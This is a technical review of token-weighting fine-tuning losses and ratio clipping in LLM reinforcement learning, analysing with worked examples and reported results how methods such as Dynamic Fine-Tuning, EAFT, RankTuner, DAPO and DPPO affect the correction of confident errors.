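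Training may mainly make the model more consistent. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 1.0 it samples from its probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Li and colleagues tested mathematics at 1.0 but medicine and the puzzles at 0. Wu and colleagues also tested mathematics at 1.0. Sampling can pick a bad token even when its probability is low, and a long solution gives more chances for this to happen. If each token has a 0.2 percent chance of being an error that ruins the solution, a 500-token solution avoids such errors 37 percent of the time. Halving that chance raises the figure to 61 percent without any new mathematical knowledge. A loss that concentrates probability on the tokens the model already favours therefore has an advantage in the mathematics tests that it lacks in the other two domains.

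*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It reports average accuracy over 16 attempts and the share of problems the model solved at least once in those attempts.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| Standard loss | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| Weight p from the frozen untrained model | 39.65 | 68.62 |

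Dynamic Fine-Tuning raises the average score by 15 points, but the model can solve fewer different problems than it could before training. It becomes more reliable on some problems it could already solve and can no longer solve others.

A result from Li, He and colleagues also fits this explanation. They fine-tuned with the standard loss, froze the learned changes, and then trained small gates that strengthen, weaken or reverse those changes. They trained the gates only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.60 percent on mathematics, 6.08 points more than with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. So a model can learn from every token at full weight and still do well, provided that a later step lowers the entropy of its predictions.

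Greater consistency can't be the full explanation, because the standard loss also cut the share of problems solved at least once, from 64 to 56 percent. Training on everything therefore did some damage. Some of the improbable tokens in these solutions are presumably errors, and many are just unfamiliar wording. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that still had very low probabilities after Dynamic Fine-Tuning were mostly punctuation and small words such as "the" and "let", which a model loses nothing by failing to imitate.

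### Capability or label quality

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same 140,000 general instructions and compared the answers of the −p and −log p versions. The −p version won 41.0 percent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent at 7 billion and 57.5 percent at 14 billion. On mathematics, its lead grew steadily from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The continuum predicts both trends, but in the instruction experiment the learning rate also fell, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 10⁻⁶ for the largest, as did the batch size.

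Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the reliability of the labels matters at least as much as the model's ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 82 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Training on the original labels raised this to 95.0 percent with the standard loss and 93.4 percent with −p. After the researchers corrupted some of the labels, the model scored only 27.0 percent with the standard loss but still reached 91.6 percent with −p. The starting model was the same in both cases, so a difference in ability cannot explain why the order reversed. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because the paper describes the noise only as small, yet 27 percent is close to guessing among four options.

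The theorem behind the continuum also depends on label noise. When the label is right, a larger weight reduces the error faster at the start of training, so −log p works better than 1 − p even for a strong model. The proof that 1 − p is better for strong models requires wrong labels to be common enough. So the choice of loss again depends on how the model's error rate compares with the labels' error rate. The loss −p works better on mathematics solutions scraped from many sources because the model is good and the data is mediocre, while −log p works better on clean answers to science questions, although the model is good there too.

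Later results don't fit neatly on a single continuum. Xie and colleagues trained two mathematics models on 15,000 problems from OpenR1, whose solutions come from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 19.71 percent with the standard loss and 39.00 percent with −p, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.55 percent with the standard loss and 32.20 percent with −p. If capability determined which loss worked better, the larger model should have been the one that benefited from −p. In medicine, they found that LLaMA-3.1-8B did almost nine points better with the standard loss, whereas Li and colleagues had found a gap of about one point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming, supposedly a strong domain, and it did slightly worse with Dynamic Fine-Tuning than with the standard loss. Both versions did much worse than the model before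 fine-tuning.

Part of the problem is that the model's strength is measured by an average, which can hide a confident error. If a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.9 each and the tenth, "Canberra", 0.001, the mean is 0.81, the same as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. By this measure the model is strong and −p is the natural choice of loss, but −p gives almost no weight to "Canberra", the one token the model needs to learn.

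### Missing knowledge or entrenched errors

The −p loss fails most clearly on the puzzles. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss reinforcing the model's errors, but a model that has never seen such puzzles may not strongly favor any wrong answer. A low starting probability for the right token is enough to delay learning, whether the remaining probability is on one wrong token or spread over thousands.

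Some of the evidence does point to simple delay. After training on the puzzles, the mean probability of the training tokens was lower with −p than with −log p, even though minimizing −p means maximizing that mean. Training with −p had therefore not reached the minimum of its loss.

Delay alone would have left the models roughly as they were, but their answers got worse. Besides exact matches, Li and colleagues scored how similar each answer was to the right word. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.92 before training, 82.48 after the standard loss and 10.15 after −p. LLaMA-3.1-8B also scored 10.15 after −p, down from 30.17. Unless the matching score is a copying error, a likely explanation is that both models had come to give much the same answer to every puzzle. The loss −p would encourage that in a model that cannot yet read the drawings, because it rewards putting all the probability on the most common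 token. In that case, training would have created a new fault rather than strengthened an old belief.

Factual questions are a better test for entrenched errors. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. Its accuracy rose from 31.24 to 36.62 percent with the standard loss but fell to 30.14 percent with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They write that Dynamic Fine-Tuning "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs". The absence of the gain of more than five points seen with the standard loss is strong evidence that the method hinders learning new facts. The one-point fall is much weaker evidence that old errors became more entrenched, because an average doesn't show which answers changed.

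The most direct evidence of entrenchment comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained LLaMA-2-7B with Dynamic Fine-Tuning on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked the tokens of 64 held-out answers, sorted into five groups by their initial probability under the model. Probabilities in the top groups rose to nearly 1, while those in the lowest group fell towards zero. The standard loss had the same effect, but more weakly. A weight that is never negative cannot directly lower a target's probability, so the decline must come through shared parameters. Updates that favour tokens the model already rates as probable carry over to other contexts, and the updates for improbable tokens are too small to offset this. However, the lowest group will contain unusual wording as well as medical facts. A cleaner test would start from questions that the model gets confidently wrong, with verified labels,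 and count how many it gets right after training with each loss.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to take the weights from the model before fine-tuning and keep them fixed. This stops the feedback and gave the much better results in the last row of the table above, but it delays corrections further. In the two-answer calculation, the correction takes about 1,000 units of time under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, where the weight on "Canberra" grows as the model learns, and about 7,900 with the weight fixed at 0.001. Wang and colleagues recognise that fixed weights can suppress necessary updates in specialised fields. Their second version gives full weight to a token if the original model put at least half of its probability on tokens no more likely than that one. This keeps improbable tokens where the model was undecided, but it always drops the target when the model gave more than half of its probability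 to another token, so "Canberra" gets no weight.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 744 billion parameters on carefully selected demonstrations, weighting each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token. The loss also includes a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model. The developers estimate this penalty at the target tokens as r − 1 − log r, where r is the original model's probability for the token divided by the current model's.

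For a correction, this combination can be worse than either part. If both terms are averages over the same tokens, the total weight on the push towards the target is

p − 0.1(1 − r)

At the start r is 1, so there is no penalty and the weight on "Canberra" is 0.001. Once the token's probability has risen by 1 percent, to 0.00101, the penalty cancels the weight. Between there and about 0.099, the total weight is negative, so training lowers the probability. The same happens to any target with an original probability below 2.5 percent. With the standard loss, the penalty would be harmless, because the total weight could never fall below 0.9. Training on other examples might still raise the probability of "Canberra" past this range through shared parameters, and so might an unusually large step. Otherwise, repeating the example would never teach the model the capital of Australia.

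## Fine-tuning gates that act when the model is sure of another answer

A model may give the target a low probability because it is undecided or because it is sure of another answer. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05, it may have spread its probability across twenty cities, or it may be 95 percent sure of Sydney. Entropy distinguishes these cases, and several fine-tuning methods from 2026 use it to set how much the model learns from each token. The methods differ in how they treat tokens where the model is sure of another answer.

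### Confident conflicts

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning on demonstrations often damages a model's general abilities while on-policy reinforcement learning mostly preserves them. They plotted training tokens by the probability the model gave each token and the entropy of its prediction. In text the model had written itself, tokens had either high probability or high entropy. Demonstrations from other sources also contained a large cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, which the researchers call confident conflicts. On-policy data has few confident conflicts and few corrections because the model seldom writes tokens to which it assigns low probability.

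In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues ignored every token that ranked in the bottom 15 percent for both probability and entropy. Forgetting almost disappeared on their benchmarks, and they concluded that confident conflicts are its main cause. But in a related experiment, they dropped the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and the model averaged 65.6 percent in mathematics, below its 68.3 percent before training. They infer that confident conflicts carry information the model needs for the new task. Many confident conflicts were names, such as "Jayden", or rare technical terms, and they suggest that some reflect noise and others knowledge that seldom appears in training text.

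### A weight that follows entropy

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth weight on the standard loss:

w = H₂₀ / ln 20

H₂₀ is the entropy over the model's 20 most probable tokens. Dividing by ln 20, about 3.0, keeps the weight between 0 and 1.

This formula does not include the target token. In the Canberra example the entropy is 0.14, so the weight is 0.046 whether the label is "Canberra" or "Sydney". The weight removes 95 percent of the 0.999 push on the logit for "Canberra", but makes little difference when the label is "Sydney", because the push on that logit was already only 0.03. The gate therefore acts mainly on labels that conflict with the model's prediction, even though the weight does not depend on the label. When the model splits its probability equally among 20 cities, the weight is 1 and the model learns at full strength.

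Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each token by p, dampens updates from confident conflicts. Its weight for "Canberra" is 0.001, or 46 times smaller than EAFT's. Diao and colleagues write that methods based on probability alone risk amplifying these harmful updates, but that objection applies only to rules that raise the weight as p falls. An appendix to the same paper correctly describes Dynamic Fine-Tuning as dampening updates on improbable tokens. EAFT gives far more weight than Dynamic Fine-Tuning to targets when the model is undecided. A target at p = 0.05 among 20 equally likely tokens gets a weight of 1 from EAFT and 0.05 from Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

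EAFT still delays corrections considerably. In the two-answer calculation, raising the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 460 units of time, compared with 7.9 under the standard loss and 1,013 under Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

The paper's explanation of the damage is only partly convincing. It attributes forgetting to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce, but on the logits these are only slightly larger than the gradients from undecided predictions. The total size of the logit gradient is 1.998 for "Canberra" and 1.9 for a target at p = 0.05. The paper gives a better reason when it says that overturning a strong preference takes a large change in the parameters, which other skills share.

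### What the gate preserved

For the main experiment, Diao and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-235B, write solutions to mathematics problems and kept 19,000 with correct answers. They then trained three smaller models on this data for ten passes. The mathematics score averages results on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and two years of the AIME contest. The general score averages results on tests of broad knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and working out what Chinese pronouns refer to (CLUEWSC).

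| Method | Qwen3-4B: maths | general | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | general | GLM4-9B: maths | general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Standard loss | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| Standard loss with drift penalty | 69.0 | 79.6 | 53.6 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.5 |
| FLOW | 69.2 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
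| TALR | 64.4 | 76.2 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 71.5 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

FLOW lowers the weight of whole examples that seem likely to cause forgetting. TALR weights each token by a power of its probability and sets a minimum weight.

EAFT kept the best general average with all three models and came within about a point of the best mathematics score. The Qwen3-4B result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was already good at the task and gained only one point from training. Nearly all of EAFT's advantage on the general tests came from the Chinese pronoun test, where it scored 83.7 and the standard loss scored 74.5; the difference on each of the other two tests was less than a point. Qwen2.5-32B provides better evidence, since with the gate it gained almost 22 points in mathematics and lost only 1.1 points on the general tests. A model can therefore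 learn a great deal even when training largely ignores confident conflicts.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning suppresses confident conflicts more than the other methods do, yet it caused more forgetting than EAFT with every model, and more than the standard loss with the two larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. Something else must contribute, perhaps the way this method concentrates probability on tokens the model already favours.

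Diao and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other domains. Training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on medical reasoning raised its score on medical questions from 72.6 to 73.7 with EAFT and to 73.6 with the standard loss. Its general average fell from 86.1 to 84.5 with EAFT and to 81.3 with the standard loss. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tool use raised its tool-use score from 60.5 to 60.8 with EAFT and to 61.4 with the standard loss. Its general average fell from 81.1 to 77.5 with EAFT and to 74.8 with the standard loss. The gains in both domains are too small to show much about how well either loss teaches something new.

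### The same pattern as a correction

A correct demonstration also produces a confident conflict when the model is sure of a wrong answer. Diao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the gate would suppress corrections of outdated facts and protect the errors of a confidently wrong model. Yet in an appendix they present the same behaviour as an advantage, because the gate automatically lowers the loss on a token if the model becomes overconfident about a hallucination there during training. But when the demonstration is right, lowering that loss protects the hallucination from correction.

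The training curves suggest how strong the protection is. On low-entropy tokens, the prediction error fell towards zero with the standard loss but stayed about level throughout training with EAFT. On high-entropy tokens, the model learned at a similar pace with both methods. Diao and colleagues take the level curve as a sign that the gate works. If the tokens were part of a correction, the same curve would mean that the model still held the wrong answer after ten passes through the data.

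Their benchmarks could not detect such a failure. The answers in the mathematics data were verified, but nobody measured whether the models gave up particular false beliefs. Qwen3-4B had few errors left to correct, while Qwen2.5-32B had many more. The 32B model may have improved by adopting the larger model's way of reasoning, without having to replace any confident wrong answers.

Neither Diao and colleagues nor the papers on competing gates discussed below report experiments on factual corrections or safety training. Safety training could have the same problem. If a model is almost certain to comply with a harmful request, the first word of a demonstrated refusal is a confident conflict, so EAFT would give it little weight.

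### Emphasising the tokens that EAFT suppresses

Yu and colleagues want to emphasise low-entropy positions instead. In a sentence such as "The answer is, umm, essentially 5", a weight that rises with entropy is larger for "umm" than for "5", because many other words could have appeared in place of "umm".

Their method, RankTuner, compares the target's rank R with the rank one would expect if the model had chosen the token itself. "Canberra" has rank 3, after "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The expected rank E is the average over the model's own predictions, 0.97 × 1 + 0.029 × 2 + 0.001 × 3, or 1.03. The Relative Rank Indicator combines the two:

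I = 2^(1/log₂(R + 1) − 1/log₂(E + 1))

The indicator I is 1 when the target ranks as expected and lower when it ranks worse. Training multiplies the token's weight by 1/I, which is 1.4 for "Canberra".

In practice, Yu and colleagues replace 1/I with an approximation:

S = (p·s)^(−K), with K = 1/(log₂(ξ + 1))²

Here s is a lower bound on the expected rank, calculated from the entropy and the highest probability, and ξ is the larger of R and s. For "Canberra", s is 1.03 and K is one quarter, which gives S = 5.6. The approximation therefore boosts this correction much more than the exact indicator would.

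But in the mathematics experiments, S multiplies p instead of the standard weight of 1. The table compares the resulting weights for "Canberra" and for a target that is one of 20 equally likely tokens.

| Method | "Canberra", p = 0.001, model sure of "Sydney" | Target at p = 0.05, model undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| EAFT | 0.046 | 1 |
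| RankTuner, mathematics | 0.0056 | 0.05 |
| RankTuner, code | 5.6 | 1.1 |

RankTuner and EAFT therefore treat confident conflicts in opposite ways only in the code experiments, where RankTuner gives "Canberra" about 120 times the weight that EAFT does. In the mathematics experiments, RankTuner gives it an eighth of EAFT's weight, which is still more than Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives it.

Yu and colleagues justify the factor p by assuming that, in mathematics, useful knowledge is mostly in tokens to which the model already gives high probability, and that low-probability tokens are mostly noise. They assume the reverse for general tasks. In effect, the developer decides for a whole domain whether the model or the data is more likely to be right.

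Their results suggest that the gains in mathematics depend on this discount. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RankTuner averaged 37.3 percent over five sets of problems. Fixing K at 1, which cancels the factor p, lowered the average to 23.7 percent, almost the same as the 23.4 percent with the standard loss.

### Forgetting and accuracy are different tests

Diao and colleagues mainly measured what a model lost in other areas, while Yu and colleagues measured how well it performed in mathematics, science and code. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 24.0 percent in mathematics with EAFT and 34.6 percent with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. With Qwen3-8B, the standard loss lowered the mathematics average from 33.1 to 25.1 percent, and EAFT did little better, at 26.2 percent. The gate evidently did not protect the model's existing mathematical ability from the training solutions, which came from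 NuminaMath-CoT.

Li, He and colleagues retested EAFT while training only a small set of added parameters. On all three models, EAFT's mathematics average was within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning's and far below Dynamic Fine-Tuning's. Its general average was 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. But ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the general scores, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

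The code experiments are the best test of whether emphasising confident conflicts helps, but their results are inconclusive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.7 percent with RankTuner, 62.0 percent with the standard loss and 59.4 percent with EAFT. The gap between RankTuner and the standard loss is about one problem. On a version with more checks, EAFT scored slightly higher than RankTuner, with 56.1 percent against 55.8. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model did much worse after training with any of the methods.

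Yu and colleagues also tested which signals are high on bad data. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into 100 of 1,000 mathematics solutions and ranked all the tokens by each signal. The top 10 percent by entropy contained 55 percent of the inserted tokens, compared with 40 percent for surprisal and 26 percent for their indicator. So a weight that rises with entropy protects poorly against irrelevant text. The experiment did not include false labels in otherwise fluent solutions. If the model assigns high probability to the right number and the label is wrong, RankTuner's code weighting emphasizes the wrong label.

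*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which benefits from varied answers. It drops the tokens with the highest entropy, which are the ones EAFT favours. It also drops tokens where the model's prediction has moved furthest from the original model's, and adds a penalty that pulls those predictions back. At the start nothing has moved, so "Canberra" gets full weight. But as the model learns the correction, its prediction moves away from the original, and the penalty may then pull it back towards "Sydney". In mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 41.7 percent of problems on a single attempt with this method and 41.0 percent with the standard loss. The difference was larger for problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, 68.4 against 63.3 percent.

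### Lowering entropy when the right answer trails

Li, He and colleagues, whose gates rescale learned changes to lower the model's entropy, also analyse when this helps. Suppose there are two answers, and let m be the right answer's lead in logits, which is negative when it trails. Each learned change i contributes λᵢaᵢ to the lead, where λᵢ is its adjustable strength and aᵢ is positive if the change is helpful. With p as the right answer's probability, the entropy H then responds to the strength as follows:

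dH/dλᵢ = −m·p(1 − p)·aᵢ

Lowering the entropy strengthens helpful changes and weakens harmful ones if the right answer leads, but does the opposite if it trails. At p = 0.001 the lead is −6.9, so lowering the entropy would weaken whatever the model had learned in favour of "Canberra". With more than two tokens, lowering the entropy directly raises the logits only of tokens whose probability exceeds e^(−H). That threshold is 0.87 in the example, and only "Sydney" is above it.

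This condition may help explain why the rescaling raised mathematics scores with all three models but lowered scores on OpenBookQA, the school science questions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the OpenBookQA score fell from 35.4 to 30.8 percent in the largest case. Science questions depend more on particular facts, so a confident wrong answer may be harder to recover from. This is a guess, because the averages do not show which answers changed.

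The result does not apply directly to EAFT if the training code holds the weight constant during each step, but Li, He and colleagues point out that EAFT's published formula does not specify whether the weight is held constant. If the code also differentiates the weight, the gradient gains a term that lowers the entropy, most strongly where the surprisal is high. In the two-answer case, training on an example labelled "Canberra" would then lower that answer's probability whenever it was below about 0.18. Developers using this loss should therefore check that the code treats the weight as a constant.

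### Corrections that fail without a gate

A correction can fail even without the gate. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with ordinary fine-tuning until the loss levelled off, then tested them on their own training examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question and counted it as unlearned if the model chose the right answer in less than 20 percent of repeated attempts, usually five. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of the examples were unlearned.

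This figure doesn't separate confident errors from ignorance. The criterion is that the model got all five attempts wrong, which a model guessing at random among four options would do 24 percent of the time. The format also differs from the training data, so a model might be able to reproduce a demonstration and still choose the wrong option.

Xue and colleagues attribute 13.2 percent of the unlearned cases to conflict with what the model had learned before fine-tuning. That would be about 2 percent of all training examples. Other causes include missing background knowledge, contradictions within the training data, later examples overwriting earlier ones, and too little training. The conflict share is only a rough estimate. A case counts as a conflict if the model's predictions changed a lot during fine-tuning, which seems an odd way to identify a belief that resisted change. Most of the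 models are also old, including LLaMA 2 and the first generation of Qwen.

To reduce these conflicts, they continued the model's original training on a mix of general text and reference texts about the disputed facts before fine-tuning, rather than increasing the weight on the failed examples. With Qwen-7B, the share of medical exam questions that conflicted with the model's beliefs fell from 14.5 to 10.7 percent, so most of the conflicts remained. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 63.7 percent. Because some corrections would fail even without a gate, researchers would have to compare a gate with ordinary fine-tuning on the same verified corrections to find out how many it prevents.

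## Ratio clipping in reinforcement learning

Clipping, the most common gate in reinforcement learning, depends on how much a token's probability has changed since the model generated it, whereas the fine-tuning gates described so far depend on the probability itself. PPO and GRPO generate a batch of answers and then usually update the model on it several times. Clipping cancels a token's update once its probability has moved about 20 percent in the direction of that update. Since 20 percent of a small probability is very little, clipping mostly stops updates to improbable tokens. But the change is measured from a new starting point with each batch, so clipping slows corrections rather than removing them.

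### When the gradient becomes zero

Let r be the ratio π/μ for a token, where μ is the policy that generated the batch, and let A be the token's advantage. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. For each token, both algorithms maximise

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function leaves r unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. ε is usually 0.2.

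The smaller term is the constant 1.2·A when A is positive and r is above 1.2, and the constant 0.8·A when A is negative and r is below 0.8. In both cases the gradient is zero. Otherwise, the smaller term is r·A, and its gradient with respect to the logits is A·r(e − π), where e is the one-hot vector for the sampled token.

| Weight on the push | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
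| Rewarded token (A > 0) | A·r | A·r | 0 |
| Penalised token (A < 0) | 0 | A·r | A·r |

Clipping therefore blocks only updates that would move the model further from the policy that generated the data. If a rewarded token has become less probable since then, the update still raises its probability, although *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that the probability ratio r makes this update too small.

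The original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), describes clipping as removing the incentive to move r outside the range, which does not guarantee that r stays inside it. The check comes before each step, so one large step can take r from 1.1 to 1.5, and updates on other tokens can push it further because they change the same parameters.

On the first update after a new batch, π and μ are the same, so r is 1 and clipping has no effect. If the model happens to sample "Canberra", at a probability of 0.001, and earns a reward, clipping does not reduce the update toward that answer. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, point out that clipping never takes effect in fully on-policy training, which makes only one update per batch.

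In practice, r may differ from 1 even then, because most systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two get slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these numerical differences make the ratio very noisy for improbable tokens. If a system measures r against the generating program's probabilities, clipping can cancel an update before the model has learned anything from the batch.

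### Small changes with large ratios

Qi and colleagues compare two changes in token probability. In the first, a rewarded token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, so clipping would have cancelled the token's updates from 0.00012 onwards. In the second, a penalised token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 0.81. Clipping allows this second change even though it moves 0.19 of probability, compared with only about 0.01 for the first.

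*DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes a similar comparison between rewarded tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops its updates, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

Clipping is a rough substitute for a trust region, which limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. Theory guarantees improvement only if the two policies stay close. One measure of closeness is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. Qi and colleagues note that it also equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from μ. PPO applies its limit to each sampled token separately, not to this average, and an improbable token can have a very large |r − 1| even when the policy as a whole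 has hardly changed.

### A limit on speed

The algorithm in *DAPO* copies the current model into μ at the start of every round, so a token blocked by clipping in one round can rise again in the next, and clipping does not permanently filter out corrections. A token whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.0012 can then rise to 0.00144. If its probability is multiplied by 1.2 each round, it passes 0.5 after 35 rounds. If it is multiplied by 1.28, it does so after 26.

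The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, like the delay under the standard fine-tuning loss. Starting from a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.001 would add about 25 rounds. By this measure, clipping holds back unlikely corrections much less than the weight in Dynamic Fine-Tuning does.

This assumes that the model samples the token and earns a reward for it in every round. With 16 samples per prompt, a token with probability 0.001 appears in about 1.6 percent of rounds. If each appearance raised its probability by the full 20 percent and the probability stayed constant between appearances, reaching 0.5 would take about 390 rounds on average. With a limit of 1.28, it would take about 300. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the token to appear, and a higher limit helps because each appearance raises the probability more.

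How quickly a response gains probability also depends on how often its prompt appears in training. The training set in *DAPO* has 17,000 problems and each round uses 512, so each problem appears about once every 33 rounds. A habit such as starting a sentence with "Wait" can gain probability in nearly every round, but a fact that only one problem requires gets one round per pass through the data. Even with the limit of 1.28, that fact would need about 300 passes to go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, unless training on other problems also raises its probability.

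### Which tokens reach the limit

In *DAPO*, the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected only about 1 percent of tokens. Many of the clipped tokens were words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Clipped tokens had lower probabilities than the rest, and those clipped at the upper limit also had higher entropy. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the AI company MiniMax, describes the same pattern for "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha". These words had high ratios after the first update on a batch, so they were clipped and contributed nothing to later updates on that batch.

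Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and listed the 50 tokens clipped most often at step 50. The tokens from rewarded answers included "Wait", "Instead", "Next", several digits and the plus sign, and those from penalised answers included "Wait", "However" and "Thus". Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping interferes with tokens critical to solving the problems. The lists are weak evidence for this because the counts aren't divided by how often each token occurred, which would explain why "the" and the comma are also listed. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a clipped "Wait" in a right answer may have contributed nothing to getting it right.

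High entropy also means that the model was undecided at these points, not confidently wrong. Confident conflicts are rare in a model's own answers, so clipping can seldom block one. The lists therefore suggest that clipping slows the spread of new ways of reasoning, but they don't show that it keeps confident errors from being corrected.

### Looser limits

*DAPO* introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. In earlier runs with the standard range, entropy fell quickly and the model's answers to some prompts became nearly identical. Clip-Higher kept entropy higher, a benefit that *Scaling Up RL* (2025) and Liu, Dong and colleagues also report.

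Clip-Higher had a modest effect on accuracy. When the developers added several changes to GRPO one after another, Clip-Higher raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 from 36 to 38 percent, while all the changes together raised it from 30 to 50 percent. The limit is still proportional to a token's starting probability, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.0128, compared with 0.012 without Clip-Higher.

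MiniMax found Clip-Higher less effective in its own system, which made 16 rounds of updates on each batch. Its alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), caps the weight on a token's gradient but never sets the gradient to zero. For a rewarded token, the weight is A times the smaller of r and the cap, so "Wait" keeps contributing however far its probability has risen. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias to reduce noise while keeping every token's gradient. In MiniMax's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes newer models that MiniMax trained with an adapted version of CISPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and co-authors in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among the previous year's algorithms.

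A third option is to keep a limit but widen it for improbable tokens. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, require |(r − 1)·π| to be at most ε, which gives the upper limit

r ≤ 0.5 + 0.5·√(1 + 4ε/μ)

The ratio r is also capped at 10. If ε is 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can become five times as likely in one round, and a token with probability 0.1 can become twice as likely.

This method clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or DAPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with it averaged 45.2 percent on three sets of competition problems, compared with 42.4 with DAPO and 41.6 with GRPO. With the other three models, the method scored within half a point of DAPO. Yang, Dou and colleagues also changed how they computed advantages and averaged the loss, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain may not come from the clipping.

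### Limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio in the test with a measure of how far the policy has moved. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), cancels a token's update if it would move the token's probability further from μ and the policy has already changed by more than a threshold δ. Comparing the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so two versions of the method distinguish only between the sampled token and all the others. The simplest measures the change as |π − μ| for the sampled token. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are.

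The table shows where each gate starts to cancel updates within one round, and how many rounds a token's probability would take to rise from 0.001 to 0.5 if the model sampled the token and earned a reward every time.

| Gate | Rewarded token at 0.001 can rise to | Penalised token at 0.99 can fall to | Rounds from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.0012 | 0.79 | 35 |
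| Clip-Higher | 0.00128 | 0.79 | 26 |
| Dynamic clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 6 |
| DPPO with \|π − μ\|, δ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 3 |
| DPPO with KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 5 |

Qi and colleagues criticise clipping for being too strict with improbable tokens and too lax with probable ones. With δ at 0.2, the value in most of their large experiments, the version based on |π − μ| fixes only the first problem. It still allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which is a change of only 0.19. This version is never stricter than standard clipping on penalised tokens, because 20 percent of a probability is never more than 0.2, so any advantage it has must come mainly from letting more updates through. The KL version is stricter with probable tokens.

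In five large mathematics experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, both versions learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO with Clip-Higher. GRPO with Clip-Higher collapsed in one of the five, and CISPO collapsed in another. Tracking the 20 most probable tokens as well did not clearly improve the results. Both versions were also less sensitive to the exact threshold than GRPO was.

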